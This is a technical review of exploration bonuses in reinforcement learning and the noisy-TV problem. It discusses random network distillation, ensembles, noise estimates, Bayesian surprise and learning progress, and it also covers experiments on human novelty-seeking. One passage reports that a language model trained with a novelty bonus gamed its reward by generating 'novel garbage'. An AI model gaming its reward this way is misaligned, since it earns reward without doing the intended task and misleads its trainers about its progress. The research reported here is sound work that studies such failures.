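The bonus is the predictor's squared distance from the mean μ. With a variance of 1, its expected value is 1 after one visit, 0.25 after four and 0.01 after a hundred, so it should behave like a visit count. The predictor has to be compared with the mean because its error on each new draw would never average less than σ², and a bonus based on that error would itself create a noisy-TV problem.

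Yang and colleagues draw the target from a limited set of fixed random networks and add a second term that estimates 1/√n. Fang and colleagues note that their method becomes ordinary RND when the variance is close to zero. The formula holds exactly only for an ideal predictor that learns each state separately. A real network shares its weights between states, so training on one state changes its output for others. Fang and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their theory, which assumes that the target distributions of different states are independent.

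On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Fang and colleagues reported an average score of 8,238 for their method, 6,829 for Yang and colleagues' and 5,494 for RND. Their method scored much higher than RND did in their own runs, but only slightly higher than the 8,152 that RND scored in 2018, probably with a different set-up. On *Gravitar*, the method with several target networks scored higher, with 3,875 against 3,342.

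More accurate counting doesn't help with fresh static, because each new picture has appeared only once and would get the full bonus even under a perfect visit count. Ordinary RND might give a smaller bonus than a perfect count would, because its predictor generalises from one screen of static to the next.

### Novelty bonuses for language models

Researchers have recently begun to use novelty bonuses when they train language models to reason, where reward is often sparse. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the training signal usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The method in *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adds an exploration bonus only after calculating how much better or worse each answer did than expected, so the bonus does not distort that comparison.

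In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) used RND itself in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks whether each answer is right. Their target and predictor networks receive the language model's activations from three layers, averaged over the words of its solution. When they gave the bonus for every solution, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by "generating novel garbage". This is much like the noisy TV, since the model can produce unfamiliar nonsense without limit.

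They therefore gave the bonus only to correct solutions. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with a penalty of up to 1 for excessive length. The worst correct solution scores 0 and the best wrong one −1, so novelty cannot make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

This stopped the garbage, but the bonus still didn't help. On five sets of maths problems, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, solved 43.4% before this training, 45.6% after ordinary training and 45.1% after training with the bonus. The bonus made the solutions more varied, but a model can vary its solutions by rewording a method it already knows. The trained model also did worse than the original on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that the maths reward covers only a small part of what the model can do, so training can't detect or repair damage elsewhere.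 They call the drops modest, but suspect that larger training runs would make them worse.

Their remedy is to train two models. The first, the explorer, receives the bonus and looks for unusual solutions. A filter discards solutions that are wrong, exceed the length limit or repeat themselves, then picks the shortest remaining one for each problem. The second model, the student, learns from these examples and then trains with the ordinary reward for correct answers. After several rounds with the same training budget, the student solved 51.8% of the problems, compared with 47.3% for ordinary training that ran four times as long.

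The bonus here may also not fall when the explorer repeats itself. The activations come from the model being trained, so they change as it learns, and the same solution can produce different activations a hundred steps later. Some of the bonus may then reflect changes in the model rather than in what it writes. The student is protected because its own reward never includes the bonus. But the filter depends on a program that can check whether a solution is correct, and a curious agent in a maze has no comparable way to decide which observations are worth keeping.

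## Ensemble disagreement, noise estimates, Bayesian surprise and learning progress

Random network distillation avoids chance by giving the agent something different to predict. Other methods keep the forward model and estimate how much of its error more data would remove. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, start from a standard result that splits a model's expected squared error into three parts:

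$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Noise is the randomness of the outcome. Bias is the gap between the best possible prediction and what models of this kind predict on average, and it can persist if the models are too simple. Variance is how much these models' predictions differ because they learned from different samples of data.

Suppose a television shows either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The best prediction is 5, and the noise is 25 because every outcome has a squared distance of 25 from it. If models trained on a few presses predict 6 on average with a variance of 4, the expected squared error is 25 + 1 + 4 = 30. More data would remove the variance of 4 and perhaps the squared bias of 1, but the agent observes only total errors, which average 30.

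### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, reward the variance directly. Their agent trains five forward models, which start with different random weights and learn from different random samples of its experience. The bonus is the variance among their predictions:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \lVert f_k(x_t, a_t) - \bar f(x_t, a_t) \rVert^2$$

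Here f̄ is the average of the five predictions. The formula doesn't contain the next observation, so the agent can calculate the bonus before it acts.

After a few presses of the remote, the five models have seen different mixtures of 0s and 10s. They might predict 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, which have a variance of 5.84. After a thousand presses, they might predict 4.9, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.1, with a variance of 0.008. All five have converged on the average, so the agent gets almost no reward from the television. A single model's squared error would still be about 25.

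The models may not converge if every press brings up a picture that has never appeared before. The current picture is part of the input from which they predict the next one, so their input is always unfamiliar, and five networks with different weights can make five different predictions. If they predict 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, for example, the variance is 2. Training on that picture brings their predictions together, but the next picture scatters them again. The bonus falls only once all five have learned to ignore what is on the screen. Until then, the agent gets a larger bonus from the television than from a familiar corridor.

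Pathak and colleagues compared the bonuses on pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction-error bonus remained higher for the 1s even after training levelled off, whereas the disagreement bonus fell almost to zero for both. They also rebuilt the nine-room maze. The two kinds of agent did about equally well without a television, but the disagreement agent did better when the maze contained a television and a remote.

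A similar-looking bonus, the variance of the five models' *errors*, did much worse. If one model predicts 0, another predicts 10 and the outcome is 5, their errors are the same size even though their predictions differ by 10.

Because the disagreement bonus can be calculated without observing an outcome, Pathak and colleagues could also train a robot arm by adjusting its policy directly towards actions on which the models disagreed. After 700 interactions, the arm made contact with unfamiliar objects on about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for an arm that moved at random and 1% for one that learned from prediction error by ordinary reinforcement learning. The disagreement and prediction-error arms differed in both bonus and training method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

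Models can also agree on a poor prediction. Pathak and colleagues describe a robot arm handling a bunch of keys, whose movements are extremely hard to predict, though not random. If all five models predict the same average outcome, the agent gets little reward for handling the keys and moves on to other objects. This is useful if the models cannot learn how the keys move, but the agent would abandon the keys just as quickly if a larger model could learn this.

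In *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) let each model predict a probability distribution. Their bonus is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This is the formula for information gain, with a handful of trained models in place of a complete list of hypotheses.

An exploration bonus equal to the entropy of an ensemble's combined prediction minus the average entropy of its models' predictions can detect ignorance that the variance of their mean predictions misses. Suppose one model assigns probability 1 to the television showing 5, and another assigns probability 1/2 each to 0 and 10. Both have a mean prediction of 5, so the variance is zero. The entropy of their combined prediction is 1.5 bits and their average entropy is 0.5 bits, so the bonus is 1 bit. The agent could learn which model is right by pressing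 the remote once more.

Shyam and colleagues tested this on a chain of 50 states in which "left" and "right" had swapped meanings in about half the states. Their agent tried every possible transition within about 15 episodes, while two rival methods had tried 40% of them after 60 episodes. The rivals also pursue reward as they explore, so the test favours an agent that only explores. When the researchers turned the leftmost state into a stochastic trap, the agent slowed down but still explored the chain.

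### Subtracting an estimate of the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use one network with two outputs. The first is a prediction of the next observation, and the second is a prediction of how far the outcome will vary around it. The bonus is the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \lVert x_{t+1} - \hat\mu_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \eta \sum_j \hat\sigma^2_{t+1,j}$$

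The sum runs over every number in the observation, such as the brightness of each pixel, and η sets how strongly predicted noise counts against the error.

The network never receives the true variance, so it has to learn it from its own mistakes. For a single number with predicted variance v, the training penalty is

$$\frac{(x - \hat\mu)^2}{v} + \lambda \log v$$

A larger v reduces the first term and increases the second, so predicting a high variance lowers the penalty only where the network's errors are large. If the squared error averages E, the penalty is smallest at v = E/λ. For the television, E is 25, so with λ = 1 the network learns a variance of 25, and with η = 1 the bonus is 25 − 25 = 0.

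The result depends heavily on λ. At λ = 10 the network predicts a variance of only 2.5, and the agent still gets a bonus of 22.5 per press. At λ = 0.1 it predicts 250, and the agent loses reward by watching. With an accurate estimate, raising η to 2 also makes the bonus negative (25 − 50 = −25), so the agent learns to avoid the noise instead of ignoring it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues used η = 2 in their video-game tests.

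The full study, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, covers four kinds of test. On the digit pairs, a network trained in the ordinary way kept giving much larger bonuses for random pairs than for fixed ones. The network with a noise estimate learned to predict high variance for the random pairs, and its bonuses for the two kinds became about equal.

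The second test was a small gridworld of four or six connected rooms. One otherwise useless action served as the noisy television, replacing about half of what the agent saw with random values. Without the television, agents with a prediction-error bonus and agents with a noise estimate visited similar numbers of states, and both did better than agents with no bonus. With the television, exploration collapsed for the prediction-error agents but barely changed for the agents with a noise estimate. Ensembles also handled the television well, but random network distillation did poorly.

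A separate gridworld check shows how much the noise estimate depends on λ. The counts are new states visited by one of 16 parallel copies of the agent, with η = 1.

| λ | New states, no television | New states, television |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | 44 | 3 |

In theory, λ = 1 should give an accurate estimate, but the agent was still caught by the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues think that the gridworld's sparse observations make the network predict too little uncertainty, so λ has to be lower to compensate. They found the right value by experiment. A designer who doesn't know in advance what noise an agent will encounter would have more trouble choosing it.

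The third test used *Super Mario Bros.* and the Atari game *Space Invaders*, with curiosity as the only reward. An added action replaced the next frame with a small random photograph, repeated to fill the screen. This television trapped the ensemble too, along with random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that an ensemble stops giving a good estimate of what remains to be learned when the trap contains many new states. In *Mario*, the ensemble did considerably worse when random pixels replaced the photographs. Only the agent with the noise estimate avoided a catastrophic failure, but random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features both explored better than it did without the television.

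Researchers had regarded random network distillation and ensembles as resistant to this problem. The result fits the known weakness of random network distillation, because each new picture is unfamiliar to its predictor. It also shows that an ensemble's models can take longer to converge on the average than the agent has.

The fourth test looked for a noisy TV that was already part of a game rather than added by the experimenters. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives a car around mazes and robs banks. Driving out through the side of the screen resets the banks to random locations. An agent with inverse-dynamics features explored at first, then began to leave and re-enter the maze repeatedly while dropping dynamite. It couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. With a noise estimate added to the same features, the agent no longer got stuck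 this way, which is good evidence that the randomness had trapped it.

Most of the other agents escaped the *Bank Heist* trap without a noise estimate but didn't explore especially well. One variant, which predicted pixels and subtracted the noise, found that the police would leave it alone if it never robbed a bank. It explored well in two of its five runs, explored extremely well in two and stopped exploring in one.

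The method's estimate of noise is least reliable in unfamiliar places, where the agent most needs it. The method also can't separate noise from bias, because the variance it learns includes any error the network fails to remove. An agent using it to play with the bunch of keys would eventually treat their movement as noise, just as an agent using the ensemble would.

### Measuring how far beliefs move

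Bayesian surprise rewards a change in the agent's beliefs, which takes no account of how large the error was. The ideal version needs a probability for every hypothesis about the world, and a neural network has far too many possible settings to list. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximate it with a Bayesian neural network, in which every weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The bonus is the divergence between the distributions after and before an observation:

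$$r^{\text{int}}_t = D_{KL}\big(q(\omega; \theta_{t+1}) \,\|\, q(\omega; \theta_t)\big)$$

Here ω stands for the network's weights, q is the distribution over them, and θ contains the parameters of q. If an observation shifts the bell curve for one weight by half a standard deviation and leaves its width unchanged, that weight contributes 0.18 bits. The bonus is the sum of the contributions from all the weights.

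*Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) describes two shortcuts for this calculation. The first is to give each weight its own bell curve, independent of the others. If a prediction depends only on the sum of two weights, the data can determine the sum while leaving each weight uncertain, and separate curves can't represent that. The second is to estimate the divergence from one step of training instead of computing the new beliefs in full.

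Houthooft and colleagues found that the bonus worked significantly better than simple exploration rules in continuous control tasks with sparse rewards. A later experiment suggests that the quality of the approximation matters. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced the network with one that modelled its uncertainty better and kept the rest of the learning algorithm, and the agent explored more efficiently on all three tasks. Both comparisons measured task rewards, which are weak evidence of how the agent would behave in front of a noisy television.

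Random pictures could keep changing the network's weights, and so keep generating the bonus without any learning. The bonus is also slow to compute. According to *VASE* (2019), each reward requires a forward and a backward pass through the Bayesian network, whereas plain surprisal is faster but performs worse.

Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, cut the cost by giving up on beliefs about weights. Their agent describes each transition with a latent variable z, a compact summary that the model learns for itself. The model forecasts z from the current observation and action, then revises the forecast once it has seen what happened. The bonus is the size of the revision:

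$$r^{\text{int}}_t = D_{KL}\big(p(z \mid x_t, a_t, x_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(z \mid x_t, a_t)\big)$$

Mazzaglia and colleagues tested their method on exploration in continuous tasks and on scores in video games, and found that it took little compute and was competitive with the best existing methods. Their results with random transitions suggest that it also resists noise.

The formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the television has 1,024 equally likely pictures and z records which one appeared. The forecast gives each picture a probability of 1/1,024, and the revised belief gives the one that appeared a probability of 1, so the bonus is 10 bits on every press, equal to the surprisal. The method avoids rewarding the television only if the model learns to leave the picture out of z, which depends on how the designers train it.

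### Accounting for the noise in hindsight

The method that Jarrett and colleagues call curiosity in hindsight also infers a summary from the outcome, but uses it in the opposite way. Their agent looks at what happened and extracts a variable z that contains whatever it could not have predicted. It then gives z to the forward model as an extra input and bases the bonus on the error that remains:

$$\lVert \phi(x_{t+1}) - f(x_t, a_t, z_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

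If z records which of the 1,024 pictures appeared, the forward model only has to learn which picture each value of z stands for. After that, its error is close to zero on every press, although the agent still cannot predict which picture will come next.

If z contained the whole outcome, the forward model would predict everything perfectly from the start, and the agent would never be curious. Jarrett and colleagues prevent this by training z to be independent of the current observation and action. Suppose a lever always turns on a red light in one room and a green light in another. If z recorded the colour, it would reveal which room the agent was in, so it would not be independent of the observation. The forward model therefore has to learn the colours itself, and the agent earns a bonus until it does. The television shows the same mixture of pictures in every room, so z can record them.

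Jarrett and colleagues added this to BYOL-Explore, which had made no progress on curiosity alone in *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions. The modified agent explored the game well with sticky actions and performed as well as before without them. The method relies on a network to detect whether z is independent. If the network misses dependence, z absorbs things the agent should have learned. If z has too little capacity, some of the noise stays in the error and keeps producing a bonus.

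### Rewarding the fall in error

Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy rewards improvements in prediction and needs no separate estimate of noise. Suppose that during training an agent's prediction error falls from 8 to 4 in a new corridor, stays at 0.1 in a familiar one and stays at 25 in front of the television. The agent is rewarded only in the new corridor.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan pursued the same idea in the 2000s. They had a robot divide its experience into regions, track the error in each one, and favour the region where the error was falling fastest. This works when the robot has a few sensors and returns to the same regions often. Pathak and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers had demonstrated the method only with such simple inputs, and that it was difficult to scale up to images.

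Zhibo Hou, Zhiyu An and Wan Du proposed a version for images in September 2025, in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Their method, learning progress monitoring, adds a second network to the forward model. This error model predicts how large an error the *previous* version of the forward model would have made from the same observation and action. The bonus is that prediction minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale:

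$$r^{\text{int}}_t = g(x_t, a_t) - \log \text{MSE}_{\text{now}}$$

Here g is the error model and MSE is the mean squared error. The bonus is log 8 − log 4 = 0.69 in the new corridor and log 25 − log 25 = 0 at the television. Individual pictures may be harder or easier to predict, but these differences cancel out on average.

Under simplifying assumptions, including bell-shaped noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is at least a fixed fraction of the information gain, and that each is zero only when the other is. They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but this is stronger than what they prove, because a lower bound doesn't imply that a larger bonus always means more information gain. The theorem also averages over possible models, whereas the program averages over recent errors.

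On the digit pairs, the bonus reached zero for both random and fixed pairs after about 150 training steps. The noise-estimate method needed about 400 steps, and until then it gave different bonuses for the two kinds of pair. In a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit, learning progress monitoring covered 1,434 places when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when the idle action displayed a random photograph. These were the best results in both noisy mazes. In the maze without noise, a method based on the distance from past observations did slightly better than learning progress monitoring, covering 1,276 places. Across the three mazes, learning progress monitoring beat the next-best method by 7.6%.

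The table shows the share of positions and speeds each agent covered in *MountainCar*, averaged over five runs, with and without the noisy action that freezes the car.

| Bonus | No noise | Noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Noise estimate | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

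Learning progress monitoring lost the least when noise was added, but it scored well below the ensemble without it. Its lead with noise is also smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs, which was about 15 percentage points. On Atari games, it had the best score in four of six comparisons. Adding noise lowered its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and raised it by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

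The logarithm can reward trivial improvements. A drop in error from 0.0002 to 0.0001 gives the same bonus, 0.69, as a drop from 8 to 4, so an agent could spend its time perfecting predictions that were already good enough. Neural networks also forget, so the forward model may get worse at predicting a place the agent hasn't visited for a while. Relearning that place then counts as progress, and the agent could in principle collect the bonus for the same knowledge many times. The bonus is negative while predictions are getting worse, but the agent receives this penalty only if it is there at the time.

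### Rewarding new information within a plan

An agent that calculates its bonus in advance can also overvalue repeat visits. Shyam and colleagues noticed that their agent would plan to loop between two uncertain states instead of visiting many. The models don't learn during planning, so the second imagined visit to a state looks as informative as the first.

Tim Joseph and colleagues address this in *CIG* (May 2026), whose name stands for conditional information gain. The agent imagines 15 steps ahead and asks how much each step would add to what the earlier ones would already have taught it:

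$$r_t = \log\Big(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}^\top \tilde K^{-1} \mathbf{k}\Big)$$

The first term, K_tt, is the ensemble's disagreement at step t. The second is an estimate of the noise, where d is the number of values the models predict. The last term is the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps account for. The vector **k** measures how closely the pattern of disagreement at step t matches each earlier pattern, and K̃ contains the same comparisons among the earlier steps, with the noise term added.

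Suppose the noise term is 1 and the models' disagreement is 4 at each of two steps. The reward for the first step is log(4 + 1) = 1.61. If the second step is unrelated to the first, **k** is zero and the reward is again 1.61. If it repeats the first exactly, **k** is 4 and the reward is log(4 + 1 − 4 × 4/5) = log 1.8 = 0.59. Disagreement alone would give both steps the same reward in either case. If the models agree about a television, the reward there is log 1 = 0.

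Joseph and colleagues compared this with six other bonuses on 12 tasks, running each bonus five times per task without any task reward. Six tasks took place in gridworlds and six involved simulated robots. In five of the 12, the agent could trigger a distractor. In two gridworlds, dropping an object gave the floor random new colours, and in a third it changed the colour of an orb. In a maze for a four-legged robot, a particular movement changed the colour of the walls. In a puzzle with nine buttons, pressing the centre button repainted the robot arm, so the agent couldn't avoid the noise altogether without giving up part of the puzzle.

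In the three noisy gridworlds, only conditional information gain and Plan2Explore, the two bonuses based purely on ensemble disagreement, still solved the tasks regularly. Plan2Explore is an earlier method that rewards disagreement at each step separately. The other methods, including random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features, fell to almost no successes. Conditional information gain also beat Plan2Explore in all three gridworlds. In the noisy robot maze, it kept nearly all its coverage, while Plan2Explore lost some.

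Conditional information gain did not perform best on every task. On the noisy button puzzle, it was beaten by a bonus that multiplied ensemble disagreement by novelty within the episode. That bonus also did better with noise than without it, which the researchers can't explain. In one gridworld without noise, a method that spreads its visits widely had about twice as many successes as conditional information gain. Overall, conditional information gain had a probability above 0.79 of beating any given rival on a randomly chosen task.

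Joseph and colleagues describe ensemble methods as immune to the distractors "by construction". This is true once the models agree about the distractor, but nothing in the formula makes them agree. The noise term doesn't help, because it is a single number for the whole environment and can't represent the television as noisier than the corridor. If the ensemble fails to converge, conditional information gain has the same problem.

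### The methods compared

The last two columns of the table cover results with noise and the ways an agent might still collect a bonus without learning, or stop learning too soon.

| Method | What earns the bonus | Result with noise | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | Error in copying a fixed network | Caught in a gridworld, *Mario* and *Space Invaders* | Endless new pictures |
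| Ensemble variance | Spread of five predictions | Robust in a maze and a gridworld, caught in *Mario* and *Space Invaders* | Models that never converge, or agree on a poor answer |
| Ensemble information gain | Disagreement between predicted distributions | Slowed by a trap in a chain of states, but not stopped | Plans that loop between uncertain states |
| Noise estimate | Squared error minus predicted variance | Robust in its own tests, lost 60% in *MountainCar* | An inaccurate noise estimate |
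| *VIME* | Change in beliefs about a network's weights | Main tests measured task reward | Weights that keep moving without learning |
| Latent Bayesian surprise | Change in beliefs about a summary of the outcome | Reported as resilient | A summary that records the noise |
| Curiosity in hindsight | Error left after accounting for the unpredictable part | Explored *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions | A summary that absorbs learnable facts |
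| Learning progress monitoring | Fall in the logarithm of the error | Lost 12.4% in *MountainCar* | Trivial improvements, forgetting and relearning |
| Conditional information gain | Disagreement that the plan has not already covered | Ahead of plain disagreement on noisy gridworlds | Models that never converge |

These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the experiments used different environments and networks, and most were run by the inventors of the method being tested. For example, a television barely hurt the noise-estimate method in its inventors' gridworld but cut its coverage by more than half in *MountainCar*, where a rival team ran it.

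The evidence on ensembles conflicts even more, and the type of noise may explain why. The distractors in the *CIG* tests recoloured parts of a scene, while the photographs in *Mario* and *Space Invaders* replaced the whole frame. When only the floor changes colour, most of the input is still familiar, so the models' predictions can agree quickly. A new photograph contains nothing familiar, and the disagreement may then reflect only the models' different initial weights.

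## Experiments with people who meet a source of noise

Researchers long believed that people are not prone to the noisy-TV problem. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* by giving people much the same choice as the agent with the remote control.

### Sixty-one images and three disks

The researchers recruited 63 people through the website of EPFL, a Swiss university, and analysed the choices of 57. Each participant saw an image with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk brought up another image. The task was to reach any of three goal images, five times in all. The participants knew what the goals looked like, but not how many other images there were or how they were connected.

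| Part of the network | Images | What the three disks do |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 6 | One leads a step closer to the goal, one leads to a trap and one repeats the same image |
| Traps | 2 | Two lead to a trap and one leads back to the start of the path |
| Random region | 50 | Two bring up another of the 50 at random and one leads back to the path |
| Goals | 3 | Reaching one ends the round |

Participants could enter the random region from the fourth image on the path, where one disk led to a random image instead of repeating the same one. The computer gave this role to whichever disk a participant clicked first at that image, so everybody visited the region at least once. The disk leading out was in the same position on all 50 random images, so nobody had to get lost there. The instructions said that the researchers could not reveal whether the experiment involved chance. Someone who knew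 the way needed at most six clicks to reach a goal.

### Optimism about a better goal

The goals paid 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and the participants knew this. For each person, the researchers randomly chose which goal was at the end of the path. The last step led to one of the other two only about once in a hundred million attempts, so in practice nobody would find them.

Modirshanechi and colleagues use "reward optimism" to mean expecting to find a better goal than the one already found. After the first round, the 21 people who had found the 2-franc goal could hope to double their pay per round. The 19 who had found the 3-franc goal could hope for one franc more, and the 17 who had found the 4-franc goal had no financial reason to keep looking.

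During the first round, before anybody had found a goal, people learned to avoid the traps but were drawn to the random region. They spent about 14 percentage points more of their time there in the second half of the round than in the first. In the later rounds, people who had found a less valuable goal searched for longer and spent a larger share of their time in the random region. Both measures correlated at about −0.5 with the value of the goal. The preprint *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration* (2022) reports that the median search took fewer than 100 clicks. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept returning to the random region.

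Because the researchers assigned the goals at random, the value of the goal must have caused much of this difference. It is less clear that optimism was the reason. The 2-franc group had more to hope for than the others, but it also had a less valuable goal to go back to, and either could have made the random region relatively more attractive. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving everybody a 2-franc goal and telling only some of them that better ones exist.

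The analysis may also understate how strongly the noise attracted people, because it excluded six participants. Two of them, both in the 2-franc group, never finished. The other four took more than three times as many clicks as their group's average, which the researchers considered a sign of inattention. Three of these four were in the 4-franc group, so they may have been the people who found the random region hardest to leave.

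People might also have wandered because they had forgotten the way. At the end, the researchers asked them to draw the connections between a selection of images. Each link along the path appeared in at least 75% of the drawings, and 30 of the 57 people drew the whole path. This makes forgetting an unlikely explanation, although the drawings don't show how well people knew the path in the second round.

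### Which bonus fits the clicks

The researchers then fitted four reinforcement-learning models to the clicks. Each model learned the value of every disk from the payments it led to. Three of the models also learned from a bonus, which was different in each:

$$\text{novelty} = -\log p(\text{image}) \qquad \text{surprise} = -\log p(\text{image} \mid \text{previous image, disk})$$

Novelty depends on how often an image has appeared, while surprise is the surprisal of a particular click. The third bonus was information gain. The fourth model had no bonus and explored only because its initial value estimates for untried disks were high.

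If somebody clicks around the random region for a very long time, each of the 50 images makes up a fiftieth of what they see, so the novelty of an image settles at log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. It doesn't fall to zero, as a bonus of 1/√N would, because it depends on the image's share of all visits. The surprise of each random click settles at the same value, while information gain shrinks towards zero. Novelty and surprise differ when a click has a predictable result. For example, clicking a disk that always leads to the same rarely seen image produces novelty but no surprise.

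The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model was by far the best for most people, followed by the information gain model, and the result was the same within each pay group. The novelty model correctly predicted more than 40% of clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. It also came closest to the human data on a set of 43 statistics, such as the share of time spent in the random region.

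This doesn't establish that people calculate novelty. The three models with a bonus had 27 adjustable parameters each, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe them as tools for summarising data rather than theories of the mind. The versions that used surprise or information gain also roughly reproduced several of the patterns. Modirshanechi and colleagues called novelty the "dominant drive" of exploration in the experiment in their preprint, but a "candidate driver" in the published paper.

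### Was it reasonable to keep looking?

Someone who knows that a better goal exists but hasn't found it has a good reason to search the largest unexplored place. A participant might suspect that a 51st image in the random region is the 4-franc goal. If that image is as likely to appear as the others, the participant still has a 37% chance of having missed it after 50 random clicks and a 14% chance after 100. If the participant instead suspects that one of the 100 random disks leads to the goal, trying them all typically takes around 300 clicks, because nobody can choose which image comes next. The extra clicks also take nothing but time.

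Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that it was "economically rational" for the 2-franc group to keep searching, but argue that people searched the random region too much. The length of the searches supports this argument. Finding the 4-franc goal at the start of the second round could earn a person 8 francs more over the four remaining rounds, while finding it in the last round would earn only 2 francs more. Unsuccessful clicks also make it less likely that the region hides a goal. Both are reasons to search less over time, but the 2-franc group searched for about as long in the fifth round as in the second. The evidence for no trend is modest, since it comes from 21 people and favours a constant length by less than four to one.

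The 4-franc group is harder to explain as reasonable search, because its members already had the best goal. The model without a bonus explores only to find payment and would eventually stop exploring the random region. It fitted the clicks worse than the novelty model did, which is further evidence against reasonable search.

People may still have been using a sensible shortcut. Tracking novelty requires only a rough sense of how often they have seen each image, whereas estimating information gain requires a model of where every disk leads. The preprint suggests that seeking novelty could therefore be the best strategy for somebody with limited computing power. The goal also matters. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which novelty also best explained how people explored a network without a random region. It suggests that looking for rarely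 visited places is a natural way to find a reward whose location is unknown, but that people asked to draw an accurate map might do better to seek uncertainty. Dubey and Griffiths argue more generally, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, that the structure of the environment determines whether highly or only moderately uncertain things are worth exploring.

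Another experiment suggests why the searches did not get shorter. In *Novelty and uncertainty interact to regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation*, Cockburn, Man and colleagues (2021) found that people sample uncertain options when they can still use what they learn, but their liking for novelty is robust. If novelty drew the 2-franc group to the random region, they might have kept going there even as a discovery became less useful.

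### Monsters whose tastes follow no rule

In the image experiment, people had no direct way to tell how much they were learning. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave people feedback after every guess. They analysed data from 382 people who played an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn, a participant picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out the answer.

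In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In another, a second feature varied but did not affect the food. In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on a combination of two features. In the remaining family, the computer chose the food at random every time, so there was nothing to learn.

After 15 compulsory turns with each family, everybody had 250 turns to spend as they liked. The researchers asked 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families and told them there would be a test. They gave the other 186 no goal.

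| Family | Share of turns, asked to learn | Share of turns, no goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature and a distraction | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features combined | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people who were trying to learn spent about 92 turns on the random family, compared with 59 for the people without a goal. The instruction probably misled them, because being asked to learn about all four families suggests that each has a rule, and a random family looks like one with a very difficult rule. This resembles the optimism in the image experiment, where people had also been given a reason to think that the noise might hide something useful. The group with the learning goal still learned slightly more overall, with an average final score of 78.7% compared with 75.6% for the other group.

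### Learning progress as a guide

Ten and colleagues then asked whether people use learning progress, which some artificial agents receive as a bonus. They modelled the appeal of each family as a weighted sum:

$$U = w_{PC} \times PC + w_{LP} \times LP$$

PC is the share of correct guesses over the last 15 turns with that family, and LP is the change in that share between the earlier and later parts of those turns. If someone improves from 50% to 80% on the hardest learnable family, LP is 0.3. For the random family, LP averages zero.

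The model with both terms fitted the choices best for 71% of the people with the learning goal and 74% of those without it. The instruction changed how people responded to difficulty: the learning group tended to choose families they often got wrong, while the other group tended to choose easier ones. The instruction made no detectable difference to the weight they gave to learning progress.

That weight varied widely between people. On a normalised scale, it averaged only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.63 in both. The study therefore shows that learning progress helps to predict what people choose, but not that most people are strongly attracted to it. Progress is also hard to measure over so few turns. When the 15 turns are split into seven and eight, luck alone typically produces a difference of about 0.26 between the two parts in the random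 family, nearly as large as the real improvement in the example above.

Ten and colleagues also compared people whose choices depended mainly on learning progress with people who mainly sought out difficulty. The progress-driven people chose the random family less often, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the difficulty-driven people. The theory predicts this, but the researchers grouped participants by their choices, so the groups may have differed in other ways that affected learning.

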